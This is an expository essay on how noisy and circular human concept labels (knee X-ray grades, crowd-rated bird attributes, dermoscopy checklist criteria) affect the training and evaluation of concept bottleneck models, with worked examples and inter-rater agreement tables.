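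A model usually gets one film, so it lacks information that the readers had. Some of that information is in the data, because readers recorded progression between visits as fractional grades, such as 1.4 for joint space narrowing. Koh and colleagues explain that a knee at 1.2 is not necessarily worse than another patient's knee at 1.0. They dropped the fractional parts before training.

Two readers gave each film a Kellgren–Lawrence grade. A third reader stepped in if they disagreed about whether the knee was below grade 2, or about the direction of change between visits. If the third reader agreed with neither of them, all three met to settle on a grade. In other disputes, the more senior reader's grade stood.

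The "consensus" grade is therefore sometimes one person's opinion. For instance, a disagreement between grades 2 and 3 did not by itself lead to a third reading. The boundary between these grades matters outside research because several US insurers require grade 3 or 4 before they approve a knee replacement, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading*.

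OAI readers also graded 18 individual features, including spurs, narrowing, sclerosis and cysts in different parts of the joint. Two readers graded narrowing, and a third settled their disagreements only when these were about the direction of change. A single reader graded everything else, so most of the features have no measure of agreement between readers that could serve as a reliability ceiling.

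The OAI readings have also become a standard for training other readers. For a study in Shunyi, China, two readers trained at Boston University with OAI films as their gold standard, and the researchers mixed 10 OAI films into each batch of 100 to check the readers' grading. Weighted kappa was 0.82 between readers and 0.95 for repeat readings. This agreement is good, but it partly reflects how well the readers had learned one group's conventions.

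### Features that nobody graded

Apart from joint space narrowing, readers graded individual features only in participants who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier researchers and set the missing grades to zero. Zero is a reasonable guess for many of those knees, but grade 1 means possible spurs, so some of the zeros may well be wrong. A detector that finds a small spur in a knee wrongly set to zero gets a lower score.

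The zeros can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 40% of knees are labelled zero because they belong to participants whose features nobody graded, and the grades for the other knees have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A detector that could tell only which group a knee belonged to would still correlate with the labels at 0.53. If it also correlated at 0.6 with the grades within the graded group, and its scores were well scaled, its overall correlation would be 0.74. No detector could separate the groups perfectly from one film, because membership depends on both knees and on every visit. Still, part of any correlation across the whole data set comes from telling fairly healthy knees from diseased ones.

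### The concept bottleneck result

In 2020, Koh and colleagues trained their knee models on 36,369 observations from this data, covering 4,172 participants, with each observation being one knee at one visit. They dropped eight of the 18 features because at least 95% of the training films lacked them, which left too few examples to learn from. The ten remaining concepts were spurs at four sites, sclerosis at four sites, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint. The average score therefore leaves out the rare features, such as cysts, which were the hardest to learn.

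On held-out patients, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models had an average concept error of 0.53, compared with 0.68 for linear probes on a standard network. These are root mean squared errors in standard deviations, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. Koh and colleagues report the bottleneck models' mean correlation between predicted and rated concepts as 0.87 in one place and 0.84 in another. Either figure is plausible, because an error of 0.53 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. The probes' mean correlation was 0.72.

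This was a strong result for a small network, and training on the ratings produced much closer matches than looking for the same concepts afterwards. But eight of the ten concepts had only one reading per film and many zeros that nobody had checked, so the correlation could reflect the readers' personal habits as well as real skill at finding spurs.

The bottleneck also did not seem to make the final prediction less accurate. On a Kellgren–Lawrence scale shortened to four steps, the best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for the standard network. With a quarter of the training data, a bottleneck model did about as well as the standard network did with all of it. Correcting two concepts at test time cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

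### Why the concepts predict the grade so well

The Kellgren–Lawrence grade is a radiologist's judgment of spurs, narrowing and sclerosis, the same features that Koh and colleagues used as concepts. A model that predicts the grade from those concepts is therefore largely recovering a scoring rule. Correcting a wrong spur rating will usually improve the predicted grade, because spurs are part of the grade's definition. Koh and colleagues say that radiologists use these concepts directly to assign the grade, and they recommend concept bottlenecks for tasks that experts define in this way.

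Despite this circularity, the model can be useful to a clinic that wants Kellgren–Lawrence grades, because showing the spur and narrowing scores behind each grade makes the grade easier to check. But the model's accuracy is no evidence that the ten concepts capture what is wrong with the knee, because the concepts and the outcome come from the same kind of judgment of the same films. In the breast ultrasound study, by contrast, the final label came from a tumour registry, so the concepts could have failed to predict it.

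The missing readings create a second loop, because the outcome helped determine the concept labels. Readers graded spurs and sclerosis only in people who had reached grade 2, so any score above zero for those features means the participant had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit. As a result, the concepts could not distinguish most grade 0 films from grade 1 films. Koh and colleagues noticed this and merged the two grades. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same number of films and also predicts the Kellgren–Lawrence grade from ten rated concepts, so the first loop applies there too.

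Radiologists' grades can be checked against external criteria. MRI scans support the grade as a measure of structural damage. In one comparison, it correlated at 0.84 with an MRI-based score, although changes in the two over time correlated at only 0.50. The grade is a weaker guide to a person's pain. In two drug trials with 2,206 participants, average pain rose with the grade, but people at every grade reported pain ranging from the lowest level to the highest.

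### Training a network on pain instead

In 2021, the computer scientist Emma Pierson and four colleagues used the OAI films to study a racial gap in knee pain. Black patients reported more pain than other patients, even when radiologists had given their knees the same grade. The extra pain might have come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from damage in the knee that the grade didn't measure.

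The researchers trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. The score runs from 0 to 100, with lower values meaning more pain, and comes from a questionnaire about activities such as fully straightening the knee. The training and development set had 25,049 observations, and they kept 11,320 radiographs from 1,295 other patients for the final test.

Training still used the radiologists' ratings. The network minimised its squared error on pain plus a weighted sum of its squared errors on 19 rated features, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade and the 18 others. At test time it received only the X-ray. The extra targets biased it towards the features that radiologists look for, but its severity score differed considerably from their grades.

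Pierson and colleagues measured how much of the gap each severity score explained. They calculated the average difference in pain between the groups, then fitted a regression that included the score and recorded how much of the difference remained.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain points | Gap after accounting for the grade | Gap after accounting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% smaller) | 6.1 (43% smaller) |
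| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16% smaller) | 2.9 (32% smaller) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8% smaller) | 3.7 (30% smaller) |

For race, the 95% confidence intervals were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across all patients, the grade explained 10% of the variance in pain and the network explained 16%.

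As a check on their methods, the team also trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grade, and it explained 87% of the variance. A developer who looked only at this close match would have no reason to suspect that the grade missed so much of the racial gap in pain.

### Could something else explain the result?

The network's score was continuous and the radiologists' grade had only five steps, which might have given the network an advantage. Pierson and colleagues therefore sorted the scores into five groups of the same sizes as the grades. The share of variance in pain that the network explained fell only from 0.16 to 0.15, and the groups matched the radiologists' grades for only 49% of knees, which shows that the network was ranking patients differently.

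The researchers also tested whether the network had merely found a better way to weigh the features that radiologists already grade. Together, the grade and the 18 features explained 73% of the variation in the network's score. But when the researchers added these ratings to a regression predicting pain, the coefficient on the score hardly changed (0.94 before and 0.95 after). The part of the score that the ratings didn't capture also predicted pain.

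Other measures of damage explained no more of the racial gap in pain. Joint space narrowing accounted for 6% of it. Among the 22% of observations with an MRI scan, a set of MRI ratings by radiologists accounted for 2% of the gap, and the network's score accounted for 52%.

The network does not seem to have predicted pain just by recognising who the patient was or where the X-ray was taken, which would be more worrying. Adding race, income and education to the regression lowered the coefficient only to 0.83. Adding the recruitment site, age, sex, body mass index, past injuries and surgery, smoking and several other variables lowered it to 0.77. The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. When the team covered parts of the image to see which ones affected the prediction, the important areas were around the joint.

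The OAI recruited at five sites. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on four sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this with each site as the test site. On average, the network explained 13% of the variance in pain and 31% of the racial gap, compared with 10% and 7% for the radiologists' grade. The network kept most of its advantage over the grade, and some loss would be expected if a little of that advantage had come from features specific to individual sites.

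These checks are good evidence that the X-rays contain information about pain that the radiologists' grades leave out, but weaker evidence for the exact figure of 43%. In this kind of regression, the fall in the gap equals the coefficient on the network's score multiplied by the average difference in that score between the groups. The fall here was 4.5 points, so the network must have predicted roughly 5 points more pain for Black patients on average. The score also predicts pain among patients of the same race, but that does not establish how much of those 5 points comes from joint damage and how much from something else in the X-rays that differs between the groups.

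Pierson and colleagues helped to narrow this down by retraining the network without any Black patients. It still reduced the racial gap by about 20%, which is 2.3 times as much as the grade did. This network could not have learned that films of Black patients tend to go with more pain, because its training data included none. Networks trained on equally large but diverse sets reduced the gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did. Pierson and colleagues credit the extra reduction to the diversity of the training data. They may be right, because some kinds of damage could be rare among the other patients, but a network trained on a diverse set also has more opportunity to learn a stand-in for race.

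### What the pain score can and cannot validate

A pain score is also a rating, which patients give their own knees, and it depends on mood, memory, other illnesses and how each person uses the scale. It is a better external criterion than a second radiologist's grade because it doesn't come from reading the X-ray, but it doesn't measure damage. A patient can have a badly worn joint without pain, and a high Kellgren–Lawrence grade is still correct for that knee.

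The network's score also explains only 16% of the variation in pain, so it would be a poor guide to how much an individual patient hurts. Pierson and colleagues argue, fairly, that a study of group differences doesn't need to explain most of the variation between individuals. But the low explained variance does rule out treating the score as the true severity that radiologists had missed.

They also did not identify the features the network used, which is the main limitation for anyone interested in concepts. The result suggests that the standard list of rated features is incomplete, but we don't know what is missing, so radiologists can't look for it and developers can't add it to a concept bottleneck. In a bottleneck restricted to the ten OAI concepts, the extra information about pain could affect the prediction only by leaking into scores meant to measure other things.

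The possible benefit to patients is considerable but uncertain. In a simulation, the team treated a knee as eligible for replacement if it had a grade of at least 3 and the patient had severe pain. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, keeping the number of knees classed as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible rose from 11% to 22%. The team calls this analysis speculative because they had no data on how surgeons decided or whether the additional patients would have improved.

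They also called for validation in independent populations, which their five-site test does not provide because all the sites belonged to the same study. The *Emory Knee Radiograph (MRKR) Dataset* could support a better test. It has 503,261 radiographs from 83,011 patients, 40% of them African American, along with patient-reported pain scores. Ko, Choi and colleagues (2025) are instead trying to improve the ratings themselves. In *Association of radiographic structure deformity phenotypes of knee OA to clinical symptoms*, they relate patterns of joint deformity to symptoms and progression, then propose a modified Kellgren–Lawrence grade. An advantage of this approach is that readers can see what the new grade is based on.

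### Ratings made with a model's help

Developers of commercial grading tools mostly aim to reproduce the existing grade. *AI tool performs well diagnosing knee osteoarthritis*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a test in which a tool agreed with the consensus of radiology consultants as well as the consultants agreed with each other. The tool scored a perfect 1 for consistency on repeat readings, compared with 0.96 and 0.94 for the specialists, but any software that always gives the same output for the same image will score 1.

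Such tools can also change the human ratings. In *Interobserver Agreement and Performance of Concurrent AI Assistance for Radiographic Evaluation* (2024), a team led by Mathias Brejnebøl had 11 radiologists and orthopaedists from three European hospitals grade 225 knee X-rays with and without a tool called RBknee. Its maker, Radiobotics, sponsored the trial. With the tool, overall agreement rose from moderate to strong, and senior readers agreed almost perfectly.

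Three specialists had graded the films without the tool, and their majority vote was the reference standard, so the trial could also test whether the readers became more accurate. Three of the six junior readers did. But RSNA reports that the grading form was pre-filled with the tool's answers, which made accepting them the easiest option. RSNA also links about a third of the inaccurate grades to readers following a wrong suggestion from the tool.

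Agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a model and three readers are each right on 80% of yes-or-no judgments, with independent errors. Any two of the four agree on 68% of images. The majority vote of the three readers is right on 90%, and the model matches that vote on 74%. If each reader instead copies the model's answer on a random half of the images, each is still right on 80% but agrees with the model on 84%.

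| | Without the model's help | With the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reader | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two readers | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 90% | 85% |
| Agreement of the model with the vote | 74% | 91% |

The readers agree more and the model appears far more accurate, although neither has improved and the reference standard has got worse. Real readers presumably accept good suggestions more often than bad ones, so their accuracy can also rise. But a researcher who has only the assisted grades can't tell real improvement from apparent improvement.

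Assisted ratings are not an independent check on the model that helped produce them, because readers copy some of its mistakes. They also understate the accuracy of a competing model that doesn't share those mistakes. If hospitals adopt these tools widely, more of the grades in routine records will have this problem, and researchers may not be able to tell which ones. A hospital could preserve an independent reference by having readers record a grade before they see the tool's answer and storing both.

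## Bird photographs: one rating per image, replaced by a vote per species

Crowd workers, not bird experts, rated these photographs, so agreement with their ratings is weak evidence of agreement with experts. The ratings are part of CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds), the standard image benchmark for concept bottleneck models, so a flaw in them affects much of what researchers report about concept accuracy.

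### From ratings of photographs to labels for species

CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as a curved beak or a red belly, and gave a certainty score from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely). With one rating per photograph, nobody can calculate how well the workers agreed.

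Koh and colleagues found these ratings noisy. Some attributes are also very similar, so one worker might call a belly red and another might call it rufous, a reddish brown. To clean up the labels, the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got the label "black wings". The researchers then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, which left 112. Later researchers mostly use this version.

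The species vote combines ratings of different birds in different photographs, whereas a majority vote usually combines several people's ratings of one image. It therefore removes real differences between the photographs along with the workers' mistakes. Koh and colleagues' knee labels, by contrast, still described individual X-rays. For the birds, Koh and colleagues assume that all members of a species share the same attributes, but they acknowledge exceptions, since parts can be hidden and males, females and young birds can look different.

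In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph in which the bird's legs are out of view and the worker marked no leg colour. Workers had marked one leg colour in most other photographs of the species, so the vote made that colour "present" in this one too. A detector that finds no evidence of the colour in this photograph and answers "absent" is counted as wrong.

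The opposite error is more common. In about 64% of the cases where the two kinds of label disagree, the worker marked the attribute as present and the species label is "absent". This happens when only a minority of a species' birds have the attribute. Similar colour names could also cause it. If 40% of workers call a species' belly red, 40% call it rufous and 20% call it orange, no colour gets more than half the votes, and all three become "absent".

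### What a concept accuracy of 97% rewarded

Koh and colleagues reported an average concept error of about 0.03 on CUB, or roughly 97% accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems that their models had learned the 112 concepts, because every photograph of a species has the same labels. A model that recognises the species can get all of them right without detecting any of the features.

A model can reach high concept accuracy without recognising every species. Suppose it names the right species for 80% of photographs, as the best bottleneck model did, and for the other 20% names a similar species that shares 85% of the correct labels. If it copies out the labels of whichever species it names, its concept accuracy is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.97. The concept accuracy of Koh and colleagues' models can't rule out that they worked this way, though this example doesn't prove that they did.

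Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels matched the workers' original ratings on about 82% of image–concept pairs for the same 112 concepts. A detector that reproduced every worker's rating would therefore score only about 82% on the standard benchmark. The researchers conclude that a model can score well above this only by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph.

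That conclusion is a little too strong, because some of the disagreements come from workers' mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked features of its body and tail. Where the vote corrected such mistakes, a detector that accurately identified what the photograph shows would match the species label, not the worker's rating.

They argue that worker error is not the main cause, since agreement rises only to 84% among the ratings with the highest certainty score, which make up about 55% of the total. But a worker can be certain and wrong, especially about a colour name. Their results also suggest considerable noise in the ratings. Two kinds of network trained on the workers' ratings agreed with about 80% of the workers' ratings of test photographs, but with 84% of the species labels, which the networks had never seen. Presumably the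 networks had learned the workers' most common answers and not their individual mistakes.

Networks trained on the species labels matched about 95% of them but only 81% of the workers' ratings. The 14-point difference shows how much concept accuracy on CUB depends on which labels the researcher uses. It doesn't measure how often the networks were wrong about the photographs, because both sets of labels contain errors.

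### How much the concepts reveal about the species

Saralajew and colleagues then trained three kinds of classifier to identify the species from the workers' 112 ratings of each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best, a small neural network, was right 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the ratings contain a lot of information about the species, but published concept models often exceed 70% accuracy.

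They treat 37.5% as the middle of a "reference band" rather than an upper bound. One worker's rating errors can cause the classifier to misidentify a bird, but a model that works from the photograph may avoid those errors. It may also detect how red a belly is, while the rating records only that it is red. A model could therefore beat 37.5% using only the named features, though nobody knows by how much.

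Some of the extra accuracy could also come from concept leakage, where the scores carry information about the species beyond the named concepts. Suppose two species both have curved beaks, and a model always scores "curved beak" at 0.93 for one and 0.97 for the other. Both scores mean "present", but the final classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. Rounding the scores to yes or no would remove this information, but a model could still recognise the species first and then output the labels that go with it.

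Saralajew and colleagues tested how well each model's concept scores predict the species by fitting linear probes to them. One model, a concept embedding model, represents each concept with both a score and a vector of numbers, and uses the vectors in its final prediction. It identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time, but a probe using only its scores was correct 69.7% of the time. When they trained the same design on the workers' ratings, the model's accuracy was 67.5% and the probe's was 52.2%. A user who inspects the scores of such a model therefore misses part of what determines its prediction.

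They also limited how much of the photograph each feature inside the network could use. Most image networks combine information from the whole picture, so a score for wing colour can depend on the beak or the background. In the restricted networks, each feature depended on one small patch of a 224 × 224 pixel image, and each concept's score came from its highest-scoring patch.

| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy (species labels) | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
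|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The fall from 72% to 43% suggests that much of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside the patch where a person would look for the feature. Some of that outside information was probably legitimate, because a small patch may not show enough of the bird to judge its shape or a pattern that covers several parts. The researchers also had to change the type of network, which may have had other effects. They do not present the figures as an exact causal breakdown.

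Training the 33-pixel network on species and concepts together had a clearer effect. The species accuracy recoverable from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while its concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. The network was still limited to small patches, so the extra information probably came from the drift in concept scores that joint training can cause.

Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, provided the leakage is properly localised within the model. If two species differ mainly in a feature that isn't among the 112, a strict bottleneck will confuse them, however well it detects those 112. Saralajew and colleagues agree, and count CUB as a case with an incomplete list, but they object to crediting the named concepts with accuracy that comes from something else.

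### Which part of the bird the scores depend on

With the patch-based network, the researchers could check where the evidence for a concept came from. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts, so they measured whether the highest-scoring patch for a concept was near the right part. They counted a patch as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of that part. They tested a concept only when it was present, the network had detected it, and the part was visible.

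When the network was trained on species labels, the patch was correct for 80% of head and beak concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The network was mostly using the head to predict features of the rest of the bird. This makes sense because, if every photograph of a species has the label "striped tail" and the head identifies the species, the head is a reliable cue for a striped tail.

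Training on the workers' noisier ratings reduced this problem but did not solve it for small parts. The share of correct patches rose to 46% for body concepts and fell to 59% for head and beak concepts. It reached only 8% for tail concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part that each concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. For the patch-based network, again trained on species labels, scores ranged from −1 to 1 and fell by an average of 0.437. This was 0.355 more than when a random area was blurred, so the scores did respond to evidence in the relevant part. But the fall averaged 0.755 for concepts on the head and only 0.135 for those on other parts.

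In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered a score by just 0.034 on average, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The scale may explain some of this, because a large change in the underlying evidence can barely move a score that is very close to 1. Even so, a user would see the model change its answer with little change in the concept scores to explain why.

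### Correcting concepts when people are unsure

If a score for "curved beak" actually tracks the species' head pattern, and a person corrects the score after looking at the beak, the final classifier will wrongly use the corrected score as evidence of the head pattern. Saralajew and colleagues raise this problem but did not test corrections. Most tests of corrections on CUB would not reveal this problem, because they simulate a person's corrections using answers taken from the species labels.

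Koh and colleagues ran such a simulation, correcting a concept only if the relevant part was visible. They still called their results optimistic, because the simulation assumes that people make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced all 112 concepts with the species labels and got a species accuracy of 99.8%. Each species has its own combination of labels, so correcting all of them reveals the species. The 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues got from real ratings better indicates how useful one worker's answers are, although their classifiers did not have the photographs.

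For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) collected corrections from people who could say how unsure they were. Each of 89 crowd workers rated two photographs on all 28 groups of attributes, such as wing colour or beak shape. The workers picked every option they thought plausible and dragged a bar to give each one a probability, which produced 4,984 sets of probabilities. Existing models had misclassified about half the photographs, so the set was harder than CUB as a whole.

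The researchers checked the workers' calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities matched the share of answers that were right. Most workers did reasonably well, but many of their correct answers were easy zeros for rare options such as purple. On average, they set high probabilities too high and low ones too low. The most common values were 0 and 100, with another peak at 50, where the bar started, so some of the numbers reflect the form more than the workers' beliefs.

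Collins and colleagues scored these probabilities against averages for the species, which they say are not definitive ground truth. So a worker who can't see a bird's wing and honestly spreads the probability over several shapes may count as badly calibrated, while one who recognises the species and remembers its wing shape may score very well. The workers also gave substantial probability to attributes that the cut to 112 had removed, which supports the view that the usual list is incomplete.

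Concept embedding models performed poorly with these answers. Some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to a right one, while others made a right prediction wrong. Training on uncertain labels, which researchers have also tried with pathologists' ratings of prostate tissue, prevented some of the failures. For the bird photographs, these labels came from the certainty scores of the original CUB workers, which are hard to convert into probabilities. A worker who marked a beak shape as "probably" right might have meant 60% or 90%, and might have been choosing between two shapes or among all of them. Collins and colleagues found that the way the scores were converted could change the results greatly.

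*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* illustrates a simpler precaution.

In the 2026 user study, participants saw concept predictions for two species of sparrow. The researchers chose six concepts, leaving out more subjective ones such as the main colour of the body. They kept only test photographs in which every relevant part of the bird was clearly visible. This makes the species labels much safer to use, but also excludes photographs with the hidden parts and odd angles that users would meet in practice.

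### Training on mislabelled concepts

Since 2025, researchers have also studied how wrong concept labels affect a model during training. Park and colleagues treated the species labels as clean, then flipped each label in each photograph with a fixed probability.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

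Species accuracy can therefore collapse even when average concept accuracy falls only modestly. Averaging obscures the cause, because the loss of accuracy was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which tended to be the ones that mattered most for identifying the species. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on these concepts was 39.6%, compared with 98.6% on the others.

Park and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions that change little when the network's weights are slightly disturbed. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. The second was to correct the concepts the model was least certain about. Correcting five of these raised accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, while correcting five chosen at random raised it only to 56.2%. The corrections were simulated, and all of them were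 right.

Random flips do not simulate the errors in CUB well. There are about 30 training photographs per species, so a majority vote would correct almost all independent errors at a rate of 20%. The errors that remain after the vote are systematic, such as a hidden leg that is counted as present or a colour that is outvoted because workers used different names for it. Park and colleagues also tested errors that occurred only where the species label was wrong, but they describe this as a relatively simple case.

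Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the training rule instead. Their model draws a guess for each concept from its own probabilities, and training pushes the model towards the label only when the guess doesn't match it. If the model gives the label probability p, the average push is (1 − p)² rather than the usual 1 − p.

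They prove that wrong labels distort these updates less than they distort the usual ones. But the proof relies on the new updates being smaller in general, and the reduction is slight where it would help most, when the model confidently rejects a wrong label. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.1, the update shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81.

The experiments are better evidence for the method. With no added errors, it raised the species accuracy of a standard bottleneck model on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%. Penaloza and colleagues also flipped labels according to the original workers' certainty, from 10% of those marked "definitely" to 40% of those with the lowest score, which is more realistic than flipping all labels at the same rate. With these errors, the method raised accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%. The AUROC for concepts rose from 0.876 to 0.913, but a model can improve on that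 measure by recognising species better, since every bird of a species has the same labels.

Their test with a covered bird gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses the named feature. When they blocked the view of a bird's white underparts, the standard model's score for "white underparts" fell from 1.00 to 0.01, which amounts to a confident prediction that the underparts were not white. The score of the model trained with the new rule fell from 0.71 to 0.53, close to "don't know". This result comes from one photograph, but they report the same tendency in their wider tests of uncertainty. The species label would still mark the covered white underparts as "present", so the standard benchmark gives the second model no credit for its more appropriate answer.

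## Skin lesions: expert checklists that do not settle the diagnosis

The crowd workers who rated the CUB photographs were not bird experts, and the species vote then hid the differences between photographs. Skin lesion ratings avoid both problems because doctors chose the concepts and rate each lesion separately. But doctors still disagree about most of the concepts, and lesions with identical ratings can have different diagnoses.

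The ratings come from dermoscopy, in which a doctor examines the skin through a lighted magnifier. An ordinary photograph shows a lesion's colour and shape, while a dermoscopic image also shows structures beneath the surface, as *A Novel Perspective for Multi-modal Multi-label Skin Lesion Classification* (2024) explains. Doctors use dermoscopy mainly to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles and other growths.

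### The seven-point checklist

The seven-point checklist names the structures to look for. According to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021), it dates from 1998, and its developers applied it to 342 melanocytic lesions (growths of pigment-producing cells). Of these, 117 were melanomas and the rest were atypical moles.

| Criterion | Points | What the doctor looks for |
|---|---|---|
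| Atypical pigment network | 2 | A brown mesh with lines of uneven thickness or spacing |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | A hazy blue-white patch over part of the lesion |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 | Irregular blood vessels, such as dots or uneven lines |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | Dark lines spread unevenly around the edge |
| Irregular dots and globules | 1 | Round dark spots of varying size and position |
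| Irregular blotches | 1 | Uneven dark patches with no visible structure |
| Regression structures | 1 | White scar-like areas or blue-grey speckling where the lesion has faded |

*The Many Roles of Dermoscopy in Melanoma Detection* sets the threshold for melanoma at 3 points, so a veil and one minor criterion are enough to reach it.

*7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets* (Kawahara, Daneshvar and colleagues) introduced the Derm7pt dataset to test whether models can score the checklist. It has 1,011 cases, each with an ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image, a diagnosis and one value for each criterion. The values are more detailed than the checklist needs. The pigment network, for example, can be absent, typical or atypical, and blood vessels have eight options.

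As with the bird photographs, agreement between raters cannot be measured from one value per criterion, so evidence about it has to come from other studies. *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2026) analyses the dataset in detail but does not report who chose the values or how many people did.

### How well dermatologists agree on each criterion

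Giuseppe Argenziano, one of the dataset's authors, had earlier led an internet study of rater agreement. For *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003), Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues had 40 experienced users of dermoscopy rate 108 lesions and then rate 20 of them again. They calculated agreement on the criteria from 85 melanocytic lesions.

*Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) analysed ratings of 477 lesions by 130 participants recruited through the International Dermoscopy Society's website. Of these participants, 73 were dermatologists, and a median of 12 participants rated each lesion. *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022) used 200 images, half of them melanomas. The 2016 figures are intraclass correlations,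 which are much like kappa for yes-or-no answers.

| Criterion | Kappa, 2003 | ICC, 2016 | Kappa, 2022 | Kappa for the same observer, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Irregular dots and globules | 0.34 | 0.06–0.14 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
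| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Agreement between observers was below 0.5 for every criterion in all three studies. It was comparatively high for regression structures and the pigment network in 2003 and 2022, and poor for irregular blotches in 2003 and 2016. Agreement on the veil was low but very steady. If a single observer's ratings are as reliable as in 2003, a perfect detector's correlation with them would be at most about 0.68 for regression structures and 0.49 for blotches.

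The 2016 figures are lower partly because the participants' experience varied more. The rating form also divided dots and globules by colour and listed regression, scars and blue-grey granules as separate items, so two people who saw the same scar could disagree because one ticked "scar" and the other "regression".

Carrera and colleagues found better agreement on the lesion's overall "architectural disorder", a broader judgment that isn't on the checklist, with an ICC of 0.43. It also helped to separate the diagnoses, as participants marked the disorder as severe in 39% of their ratings of melanomas and 13% of those of moles.

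Observers in the 2003 study agreed with their own earlier ratings much more than with each other's. This suggests that many of them applied a stable personal standard, though some were very inconsistent and the repeat test had only 20 lesions. (The perfect score for vessels means little, because vessels were rarely visible.) As in the breast ultrasound study, a model trained and tested on one consistent observer's ratings could score well by learning that observer's standard.

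### Ratings that may follow the diagnosis

The 40 observers also agreed more on the diagnosis than on most of the criteria. Kappa was 0.55 when they judged the overall pattern and 0.47 when they used the checklist. Carrera and colleagues suggest that experts may form a diagnosis first and then look for criteria that fit it.

If so, the ratings have the problem that blinding is meant to prevent, and a concept bottleneck model trained on them would make the criteria seem more informative than they are. Carrera and colleagues tried to avoid this by not asking participants for a diagnosis.

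In 2003, observers marked regression structures in 64% of melanoma ratings and 24% of ratings of other melanocytic lesions. In 2016, participants marked them in 18% and 10%, respectively. The difference may be smaller because knowing the diagnosis influenced the earlier ratings, but less experienced raters and the different form could also explain it.

### Agreement on textbook examples

Vague definitions might matter less when a structure is obvious. For *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (2024), Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues asked leading experts for images in which they were certain a particular structure was present. Twenty experts, given no definitions, then rated 248 such images, with five experts per image.

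| Structure | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular globules | 82% | −0.10 | 0.78 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |
| Atypical pigment network | 70% | −0.06 | 0.58 |

The kappas are very low because nearly every correct answer was "present". Kappa can fall below zero on such lopsided data even when raters rarely disagree.

Liopyris and colleagues therefore rely on Gwet's AC1, which is a reasonable way to measure whether experts recognise a clear example. But images chosen because they show a structure can't be used to measure how often experts would report it where it is absent. The high AC1 values therefore do not contradict the low kappas from ordinary lesions.

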